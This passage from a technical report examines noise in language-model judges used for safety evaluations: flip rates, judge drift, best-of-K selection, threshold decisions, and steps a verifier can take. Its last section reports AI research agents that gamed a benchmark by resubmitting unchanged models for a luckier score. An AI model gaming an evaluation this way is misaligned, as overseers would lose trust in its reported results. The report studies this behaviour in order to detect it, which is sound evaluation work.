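| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

On Arena-Hard, the judge's noise alone was enough to leave three or four pairs unresolved. When the prompts varied as well, the noise added at most one unresolved pair, because most of the pairs it affected were already too close for 500 prompts to separate.

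The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how close the candidates are. Haiku hardly ever changed a verdict but still left three pairs unresolved in the runs-only test, probably because those candidates were almost exactly tied. Ayyagari warns that a group of models with more varied abilities would have fewer unresolved pairs, and estimates that differences under 3 points on Arena-Hard are generally too small to trust.

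These results are compatible with the finding that sampling often matters more than the choice of questions, because the two studies measured different kinds of randomness. Ayyagari kept the candidates' answers fixed and ran the judges at temperature zero, so the only randomness came from the judges, which were fairly stable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* sampled new answers, usually at higher temperatures. A safety test that samples new responses at temperature 1.0 has both kinds of randomness, and neither study measured that case.

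### Shifts that stay outside the error bar

The ±3.1 and ±7.0 points in the worked claim both leave out shared shifts. Suppose the developer rewrote the judge's instructions between the two measurements, and the new version lowered scores by 4 points, close to Yorke's 4.09-point shift. Only 2 of the 6 points would then come from the intervention. Using 20,000 prompts instead of 200 would shrink the ordinary range from ±7.0 to ±0.7 points, but the measured drop would still be 4 points too large. More prompts also wouldn't remove the 7.2-point gap between two equally safe models that a judge with unequal error rates produced in an earlier example.

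More data can make an error bar less trustworthy. Messing simulated this by using language-model judges' scores for up to 2,000 Chatbot Arena matches to estimate the average over three judges and five judge prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained this average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The additional matches narrowed the intervals around the result of that one setup, which could differ from the average.

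Some shifts in score are too large for grading noise to explain. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a fixed set of rules gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order and raised Haiku's rate by 40 points. Even if a test had only 50 prompts and every verdict were a coin toss, two gradings would differ by no more than about 20 points 95% of the time.

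### Reporting the lowest of several gradings

The calculations so far assume that the developer reports whatever score comes out. A developer who grades the same responses several times and reports only the lowest harm score benefits from the noise. If the scores from *K* gradings are independent and roughly normally distributed, the expected gain is the standard deviation of one score times the expected maximum of *K* standard normal values, which is 1.16 for five gradings.

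With a flip rate of 20% and 200 prompts, one score has a standard deviation of √(0.20/400), or 2.2 points. Reporting the lowest of five therefore gains 2.6 points on average:

| Number of gradings | Average gain at *f* = 5% | Average gain at *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |

If the developer also reported the highest of five scores for the original model, the expected drop would be 5.2 points even without any intervention. An honest researcher will also report scores that are too low if they re-run the judge after every disappointing result, because "something must have gone wrong", and stop after a good one.

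If a developer reports the lowest of five gradings, a new grading should come out 2.6 points higher on average, which exposes the selection. Regrading with the same rubric doesn't expose a developer who tried five rubrics and kept the one with the lowest score, because that rubric shifts the score in the same way each time.

An earlier investigation found that 27 private variants of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before launch and only the best score became public. Messing calculated how much this selection would raise the published score if all 27 variants were equally good. The table shows the expected gain in Elo points, the unit of the site's ratings, first with the 4,676 matches in the study and then with 3,464 votes per model, the typical number at launch.

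| How matches are scored | Gain in the study | Projected gain at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

When people do the scoring, collecting more votes removes most of the advantage, because most of the noise comes from the choice of voters and matches. When one language model judge does the scoring with one prompt, most of the advantage remains. Averaging over several judges and prompts reduces it.

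### Pass or fail

Noise matters most when a score is close to a limit, because a small change can reverse a decision. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets two such limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie.

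Suppose a test has 200 restricted questions. The judge always marks two of them as answered, and marks each of another 20 as answered half the time. The flip rate is 5%, and the average score is 6%, so the model should fail. But it passes whenever the judge counts nine answers or fewer, which happens in 13% of gradings. If the developer can grade the responses up to five times and needs to pass only once, the chance of passing rises to 51%, even though taking the best of five gradings improves the score by little more than a percentage point on average.

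Real scores have come close to one of these limits. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports MASK rates of 0.49 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.46 without it, up from 0.43 for Grok 4. xAI released Grok 4.1 about six weeks before it published this version of the framework. If the test had 1,000 questions and two runs disagreed on 10% of them, a repeat of the 0.49 run would score 0.50 or higher about one time in six. For the later Grok 4.20, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.27, which is too far from the limit for this kind of noise to matter. The card gives no error bars for the MASK rate or for the refusal tests, which a separate model graded.

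A developer can reduce the risk by leaving a margin below the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the test has 200 prompts. To keep the chance of passing a model exactly at the limit below about 5%, the developer would have to require a measured score under about 3.2% if the prompts are fixed and the flip rate is 5%, or under about 2.5% if the prompts are only a sample of the requests that matter. The rules for accepting risk in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, mention "appropriate safety margins" and the reliability of the evaluation methods, but they no longer contain numerical limits.

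A margin for random noise doesn't protect against a change of judge. In *MUSE*, two judges gave the same responses scores of 12.1% and 4.7%, so a 5% limit would lead to opposite decisions depending on the judge.

The limit may also need adjusting for the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's score by substituting it for the true rate θ in the earlier equation for the expected raw score. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, a true limit of 5% becomes 6.4%. With a specificity of 90%, it becomes 14%, and keeping the limit at 5% would fail even a model that never responds harmfully. A judge that misses half of the harmful responses but has no false positives needs a stricter limit of 2.5%. As with corrected scores, the tester has to estimate both error rates from human labels, so the new limit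 is uncertain too.

### Which remedy works for which source

In this table, "more verdicts" means grading the same responses again with the same judge and averaging the results.

| Source | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Grading noise | Flip rates of 0.13% to 9.7% at temperature zero (Ayyagari), or ±0.5 to ±4.3 points between two gradings of 200 responses | More prompts or more verdicts |
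| Response noise | Two runs disagree on about 4% of requests at temperature zero and 10% at 1.0 (*The Instability of Safety*) | More prompts, or more responses to each prompt |
| Choice of prompts | 5 to 7 of 9 neighboring pairs unresolved on Arena-Hard even without grading noise (Ayyagari) | More prompts |
| Lowest of five gradings | 2.6 points at a flip rate of 20% on 200 prompts | More prompts, or more verdicts averaged into each score |
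| New instructions for the judge | 4.09 points on a general benchmark (Yorke) | Neither |
| New judge model | 7.4 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (*MUSE*) | Neither |
| Judge errors that differ between target models | 7.2 points in the invented example | Neither |

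## How a verifier can control grading noise

A *verifier* may want to check the earlier claim that safety training cut harmful responses from 18% to 12% on 200 prompts. Changing one thing at a time, starting with the easiest check, teaches the verifier more than rerunning the whole test. If a full rerun gives 16% for the trained model, the difference from 12% could come from the target model, the judge or chance.

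### Recompute the score from the stored files

The verifier first asks for the stored responses, the exact prompts sent to the judge and the judge's raw output, from both before and after the training. The verifier can then recompute the percentages without any model calls, which catches arithmetic mistakes, missing items and parsing errors.

Parsers differ in which label they take from a judge's output. Larsen's software in *The Instability of Safety* takes the first label. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, takes the last grade, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. If a judge writes "Not REFUSE, because the steps would work: COMPLY", the first rule gives a refusal and the second gives compliance.

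The files should include every judge call, not only the calls behind the published score. If 40 of the 200 responses are borderline and the judge labels each one harmful half the time, one grading flags 20 of them on average. The developer might then, in good faith, double-check the flagged responses but not the ones labeled safe. If it clears those that the judge now labels safe, about 10 of the 20 stay flagged, and the score falls by 5 points.

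Recomputing the score can't show whether the judge would give the same verdicts again.

### Regrade with the original setup

The verifier next sends the stored prompts to the same judge version, with the same settings, at least twice, and compares the new gradings with each other and with the original. If two new gradings differ from each other on 10 of 200 verdicts, but each differs from the original on 25, ordinary noise explains only part of the difference from the original. The judge or a setting has probably changed, or the developer took an undisclosed step such as the selective double check.

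The prompts need to match exactly, which some software makes difficult. Inspect's default templates mark the start and end of each field with a random code so that a target model can't forge the markers. The code changes with each grading request, so rescoring a saved log may not reproduce the original grades. At temperature zero, this change can help a verifier find borderline verdicts, which may flip after a trivial change in the prompt but stay the same when the prompt is identical.

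If the regraded score matches the published one, the published verdicts are typical of what this grading setup produces. They may still be wrong, because a judge that misgrades a certain kind of response will usually misgrade it again.

### Grade both arms together

If the developer graded the first arm in March and the second in September, any change in the judge between those dates looks like an effect of the training. The verifier can remove this problem by shuffling the responses from both arms into one batch and grading them with one setup. Any drift during the batch then affects both arms about equally.

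In an earlier example, the developer rewrote the judge's instructions between the two measurements, which lowered scores by 4 points. Regrading both arms with the old instructions would give 18% and 16%, and using the new ones would give 14% and 12%. Either way, the drop is 2 points instead of 6.

The judge should also not know which arm a response comes from. The verifier removes model names, dates and file names from the prompt and grades each response in a separate call. These steps can't hide a model's writing style. Zhu and colleagues had five models grade themselves and one another on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations. Relative to the panel's average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave all four other models lower scores but scored itself 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale.

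Grading both arms together cancels a judge's general strictness, but not a tendency to score one arm differently, for example because the trained model apologizes more.

### Sample new responses

The verifier waits until this step to send the 200 prompts to the target models again, because doing so earlier would have changed the responses and the verdicts at the same time. The new run uses the original model versions and settings, and the verifier shuffles the old and new responses into one batch for grading. If the trained model's old responses still score 12% and its new ones score 17%, the judge isn't the cause of the difference. Either the stored sample was lucky or the provider now serves the model differently.

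To support a claim about a training method rather than one trained model, a verifier also needs to test models trained with other random seeds, because the seed can affect the score, as it did in Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The verifier can't tell from new responses to the same prompts whether the result holds for other harmful requests.

### Change the judge and the rubric

The last step tests whether the conclusion depends on the developer's choice of judge and rubric. The verifier should choose the alternatives before seeing any results, because someone with ten judges to try can probably find one that makes the claim fail. Yorke recommends a small set of plausible setups, each repeated unchanged. Each setup needs its own repeats because the noise measured in one can't be used to estimate the noise in another.

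A verifier who rewords a rubric should keep its question the same. Messing requires prompt variants to have the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning. In Messing's test with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, one of five prompt versions left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ended before giving an answer. Messing excluded that version. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

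For the example claim, the plan might use two judges and two wordings of the rubric, with two gradings each. Grading the 400 responses this way takes 3,200 judge calls. The plan should also state in advance what result would support the claim, such as a drop of at least 3 points in all four setups. If the setups agree, the drop is less likely to be a quirk of one judge, but they could all share an error that only human labels would reveal.

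### What a developer has to report

None of these checks is possible unless the developer records the setup in enough detail:

| What to state | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Target model's version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and length limit | To sample comparable responses |
| Final text of every prompt, including rewording by an attack | To send the same requests |
| Judge's reported version, grading date, temperature, seed, reasoning effort and length limit | To repeat the grading or find out that it is no longer possible |
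| Complete judge prompt, including the rubric and any random codes | To avoid a shared shift from new wording |
| Parser and the rule for unreadable verdicts | To recompute the score |
| Responses per prompt, verdicts per response, and how the software combines them | To measure the same quantity |
| Serving software, hardware and batch settings, if self-hosted | To reproduce the text exactly |
| Number of gradings and the rule for choosing the published one | To detect selection |

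If a setting was left at its default, the developer should write "default" and give the value. *The Instability of Safety* does this well. Larsen lists the version of the serving program, the GPU, a batch size of 32, the seeds and a limit of 512 tokens, and states that the Claude judge ran at the service's default temperature of 1.0. That temperature is a likely cause of the judge noise Larsen measured.

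### Temperature zero

Lowering the judge's temperature usually makes its verdicts more repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

The objection to temperature zero is that it fixes one arbitrary verdict on each borderline item. If a label-only judge would call each of 100 responses harmful 40% of the time at temperature 1, sampling one verdict per response gives about 40 harmful verdicts. At temperature zero, the judge gives none. If the probability were 60%, it would give 100. Messing adds that when a judge reasons before giving a verdict, always picking the most likely token can commit it to an early choice that doesn't represent its usual answers.

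In the sycophancy test by Bohacek and colleagues, a lower temperature made the judge's scores more repeatable, but their averages were no more accurate.

Temperature zero makes sense when a single verdict has consequences, such as deciding whether a person reviews a response. For a percentage, averaging several sampled verdicts retains more information. Setting the temperature can also require turning reasoning off on newer models. UK AISI does this in its example with GPT-6 Luna because Inspect drops the temperature setting, with a warning, while an OpenAI model reasons. A tester who copies the example gets a steadier judge, but the lack of reasoning could shift the score.

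### Averages and majority votes

Averaging repeated verdicts reduces noise without changing the expected score, but taking a majority vote can change it. If the judge labels each of 100 responses harmful 30% of the time, the expected score with averaging is 30%, however many verdicts the tester collects. With a majority vote of five verdicts per response, the expected score is 16%, and it approaches zero as the number of verdicts grows.

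The majority vote can still be closer to the truth. If a judge is right 80% of the time on every response, with independent errors, a majority vote of five grades is right 94% of the time. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time on a certain kind of response, the vote is wrong more often than a single grade. A verifier should therefore use the developer's rule when checking the published score, and also report the average.

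### Archived judges and reference sets

An open-weight judge avoids the problem of retired versions because the verifier can store the model file. With batch-invariant kernels, the verifier can also reproduce every verdict exactly. An open-weight judge may grade worse than a hosted model, but this depends on the judge. In Gao's test, HarmBench's open classifier did far better than the small general models. A developer could use a stronger hosted judge for the main score and publish a second score, from an archived open-weight judge, that later testers can recompute.

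Another precaution is a *reference set*, a collection of stored responses that the tester regrades each time they use the judge. Because the responses don't change, a change in their scores can't come from the target model. Suppose a set of 300 responses has a flip rate of 10% and the tester grades it ten times at the start. If the judge hasn't changed, the average of three later gradings should fall within 1.7 points of the original average 95% of the time. A shift as large as the 7.4 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in *MUSE* would be far outside that range.

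The set should contain many borderline responses, since a slightly stricter judge will change its verdicts on those first. Rerunning Yorke's default setup changed 43.4% of outcomes that had been ties, compared with about 5% of those where the judge had strongly preferred one answer. Scores on such a set will move more than scores on an ordinary benchmark, so the tester should use it to detect changes in the judge, not to correct scores.

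The tester should compare individual verdicts as well as the average, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In a small example from Yorke's data, about 19% of outcomes under the default setup changed between May and August 2026, when the judge's name wasn't pinned to a version. But 21.2% of outcomes changed across repeated runs of a pinned version on a single day in October, so the earlier figure isn't evidence that the judge had drifted.

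A reference set becomes less useful as target models change. A judge may score two-year-old responses exactly as before but score responses in a new model's style differently. The tester therefore needs to add new responses from time to time and keep the old ones for continuity.

### How to spend a fixed budget

Using a panel of judges reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it costs more if every judge grades every response. *CyclicJudge* (March 2026) instead proposes shuffling the prompts and assigning the judges in rotation, so that each response gets one verdict and each judge grades an equal share. The judges' differences in average strictness then cancel out, and the grading costs the same as with a single judge.

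The following table applies the formulas of Zhu and colleagues to their figures for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, a general benchmark where judges give scores from 1 to 10. Each design uses 400 judge calls and draws on a panel of five judges. The last row assumes that 400 similar prompts exist, although MT-Bench has only 80.

| Design | Standard deviation on fixed prompts | With the choice of prompts included |
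|---|---|---|
| 80 prompts, five responses each, one judge for everything | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 80 prompts, one response each, all five judges | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| 80 prompts, five responses each, a random judge for each | 0.068 | 0.125 |
| 80 prompts, five responses each, judges in rotation | 0.058 | 0.120 |
| 400 prompts, one response each, judges in rotation | 0.058 | 0.075 |

The first row is high because it includes the variation from happening to pick a strict or lenient judge. More calls to that judge would hardly lower it. Once the judges take turns, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, so it is better to add new prompts than to collect new responses to old ones.

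Rotation also made rankings more stable. In simulated tests on MT-Bench with five judge calls per prompt, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of tests with a single judge, 27% with all five judges on each response and 20% with rotation.

For a before-and-after comparison, the same judge should grade both responses to a prompt, so that its strictness cancels within each pair.

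#### Errors that a panel shares

Rotation recovers the panel's average score, which isn't necessarily correct. If all five judges misclassify apologies as refusals, the average will include that error. Rotation also cancels only each judge's average strictness, not how it scores particular responses.

A tester also cannot measure a judge's strictness once and subtract it on every benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval. Including the target model on the panel also introduces self-preference. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place on MT-Bench when it was the judge, but the panel ranked it last.

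#### The gain on a safety benchmark

Messing's projections for the safety benchmark AILuminate show a much smaller gain at equal cost. The best designs that cost the same as using one judge, one judge prompt and 141 items would lower the standard error by only 9%. The 49% reduction mentioned earlier would take three judges with three prompts each, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeated verdicts would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

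The 9% is probably so small because every judge in these designs grades every item, so three judges can grade only a third as many items as one judge on the same budget. Rotation avoids this trade-off and might do better, but Zhu and colleagues tested it only on MT-Bench and MindEval.

#### When extra verdicts are worth buying

A new response also costs money, especially if the target model has to work through a long task. Let *c<sub>R</sub>* be the cost of a response and *c<sub>G</sub>* the cost of a verdict. With the variances σ<sub>R</sub>² between responses and σ<sub>G</sub>² between verdicts, the cheapest way to reach a given precision on fixed prompts is to collect about this many verdicts per response:

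$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_R^2}\cdot\frac{c_R}{c_G}}$$

With the earlier values of 0.03 for grading and 0.06 for responses, *r* is 0.7 if a response and a verdict cost the same, so one verdict is enough. If a response costs 50 times as much, *r* is 5.

Repeated verdicts are more useful in some categories than in others. In Messing's data, the variance between repeated verdicts was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. A small pilot with several judges and prompts can show where the noise is before the tester commits the budget. Messing found that a pilot gave the same qualitative guidance as a full run eight times its size.

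### How many repeats

Authors who recommend a number of repeats often have different goals:

| Source | Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *The Instability of Safety* | One response per prompt at temperature 0, three at 0.3, five at 0.7 or 1.0, and ten when pooling temperatures | Over 97% agreement with the majority label |
| Ayyagari | At least five gradings per judge | A confidence interval for the flip rate |
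| Monteuuis and colleagues | More than five verdicts per response | A stable score when every verdict must be "harmful" |
| Yorke | An unchanged repeat of every setup | To separate noise from the effect of new instructions |
| Messing | Three judges with three prompts, one verdict each | A 49% lower standard error on AILuminate |

Larsen's figure of five responses has weak support. At temperature 1.0, three responses agreed with the majority label 94.8% of the time and five agreed 100% of the time, but the majority label came from those same five responses, so their perfect agreement was guaranteed. Matching the majority label is also a questionable goal for a safety test, since that label can hide an occasional harmful response.

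Ayyagari's five gradings are easier to justify. If 20 of 200 stored responses are borderline, each equally likely to get either verdict, the true flip rate is 5%. An estimate from two gradings is accurate to within about 2.2 percentage points, and one from five gradings, which form ten pairs, to within about 0.7. Two gradings are enough to detect a very noisy judge, but not to distinguish a flip rate of 4% from one of 6%.

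### Current practice

Evaluation software has defaults for many of these choices. In Inspect, each grader gives one verdict per response, normally with the provider's default temperature and no seed. If the tester doesn't name a grader, the model under evaluation grades its own responses, unless the tester turns on a setting that produces an error instead.

For reproducible grades, UK AISI advises testers to set the temperature to zero and fix a seed where possible, then run several "epochs" and check how much the grades vary. Each epoch repeats the whole item, and the target model normally writes a new response each time, so the variation between epochs combines response noise and grading noise. To measure grading noise alone, a tester has to rescore saved responses.

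By default, Inspect averages scores across epochs, as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains, but combines the verdicts of a panel of judges by majority vote. Averaging repeated responses does not change the expected score, but taking a majority vote among judges can. A label needs more than half of the votes, so if three judges choose "refuse", "partial" and "comply", the response gets no score and is left out of the average, even though a verifier would want to examine it. Testers can keep every judge's verdict and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, but Inspect does neither by default.

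Inspect leaves an item out of the average if the judge's verdict is unreadable. An empty answer from the target model scores zero and stays in the average, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. A refusal that the software detects can also score zero, so a tester who wants to reward refusals has to check how the scorer treats them.

The panel in Microsoft's *Grader*, by contrast, averages the judges' scores by default. Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.57, which passes a threshold of 0.5 even though two of the three judges scored the response below it. Moving an evaluation from one tool to the other could therefore change the result even if the responses and judges stayed the same.

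System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, don't necessarily show how often a judge would change its verdict on the same response. xAI's 2026 card for Grok 4.20 has no error bars for its refusal tests. For its August 2025 GPT-5 card, OpenAI resampled the target model's attempts, which doesn't measure variation in the judge's verdicts on a single response.

### When an AI agent can rerun the test

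An AI agent that is trying to raise a score can exploit grading noise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, some scored by fixed rules and others by language models that graded responses or whole conversations. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, combined across the benchmarks.

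The team checked 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one such rerun reached the top three for its failure, and its method was already effective. An evaluator could remove the incentive to resubmit by recognizing identical models and reporting the average of all their scores.

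Honest attempts also benefit from luck, because the reported method is the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the method's score upward. With four benchmarks of 200 examples each, a starting score of 50% and a 10% chance that two measurements of an example disagree, one method's combined result would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest-scoring one would then appear about 4 points better than it is. Noise of this size can't explain the best methods' results, which were 82% of the possible improvement for deception and 26% for sycophancy. But it could easily reorder the leading methods.

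The team also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one model talks to the target model and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The team didn't use these ratings to select the methods, so the ratings don't have the same bias. The average rating for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7. The average for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The winning method for deception did no better than one from the middle of the ranking, which scored 5.4. This could happen if the winning method ranked first by luck, although the team also suggests that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit.

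#### Checking the result

A verifier could first shuffle the existing Petri conversations from the original and trained models and have the same judge grade them again. Rerunning Petri wouldn't isolate the judge's variation, because Petri generates new scenarios each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them, so the verifier could then give the same conversations to a judge from another company.

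After that, the verifier could retrain the winning methods with several random seeds and score each new model once. This would remove the advantage of being the best of 150. It would also make the comparison with human researchers fairer, because the team trained each human idea with three seeds, while an agent submitted one trained model per attempt.

Some pass-or-fail decisions also need repeating. In a larger experiment with Qwen2.5-72B, the team rejected any model that clearly refused more harmless requests than the original. A model passed if the lower end of its 95% interval for over-refusal was at most 1.005, and the winner's was 1.004. If the winner's measured average is correct and the noise is roughly normal, it would fail a little over 40% of the time when tested on a new set of conversations.
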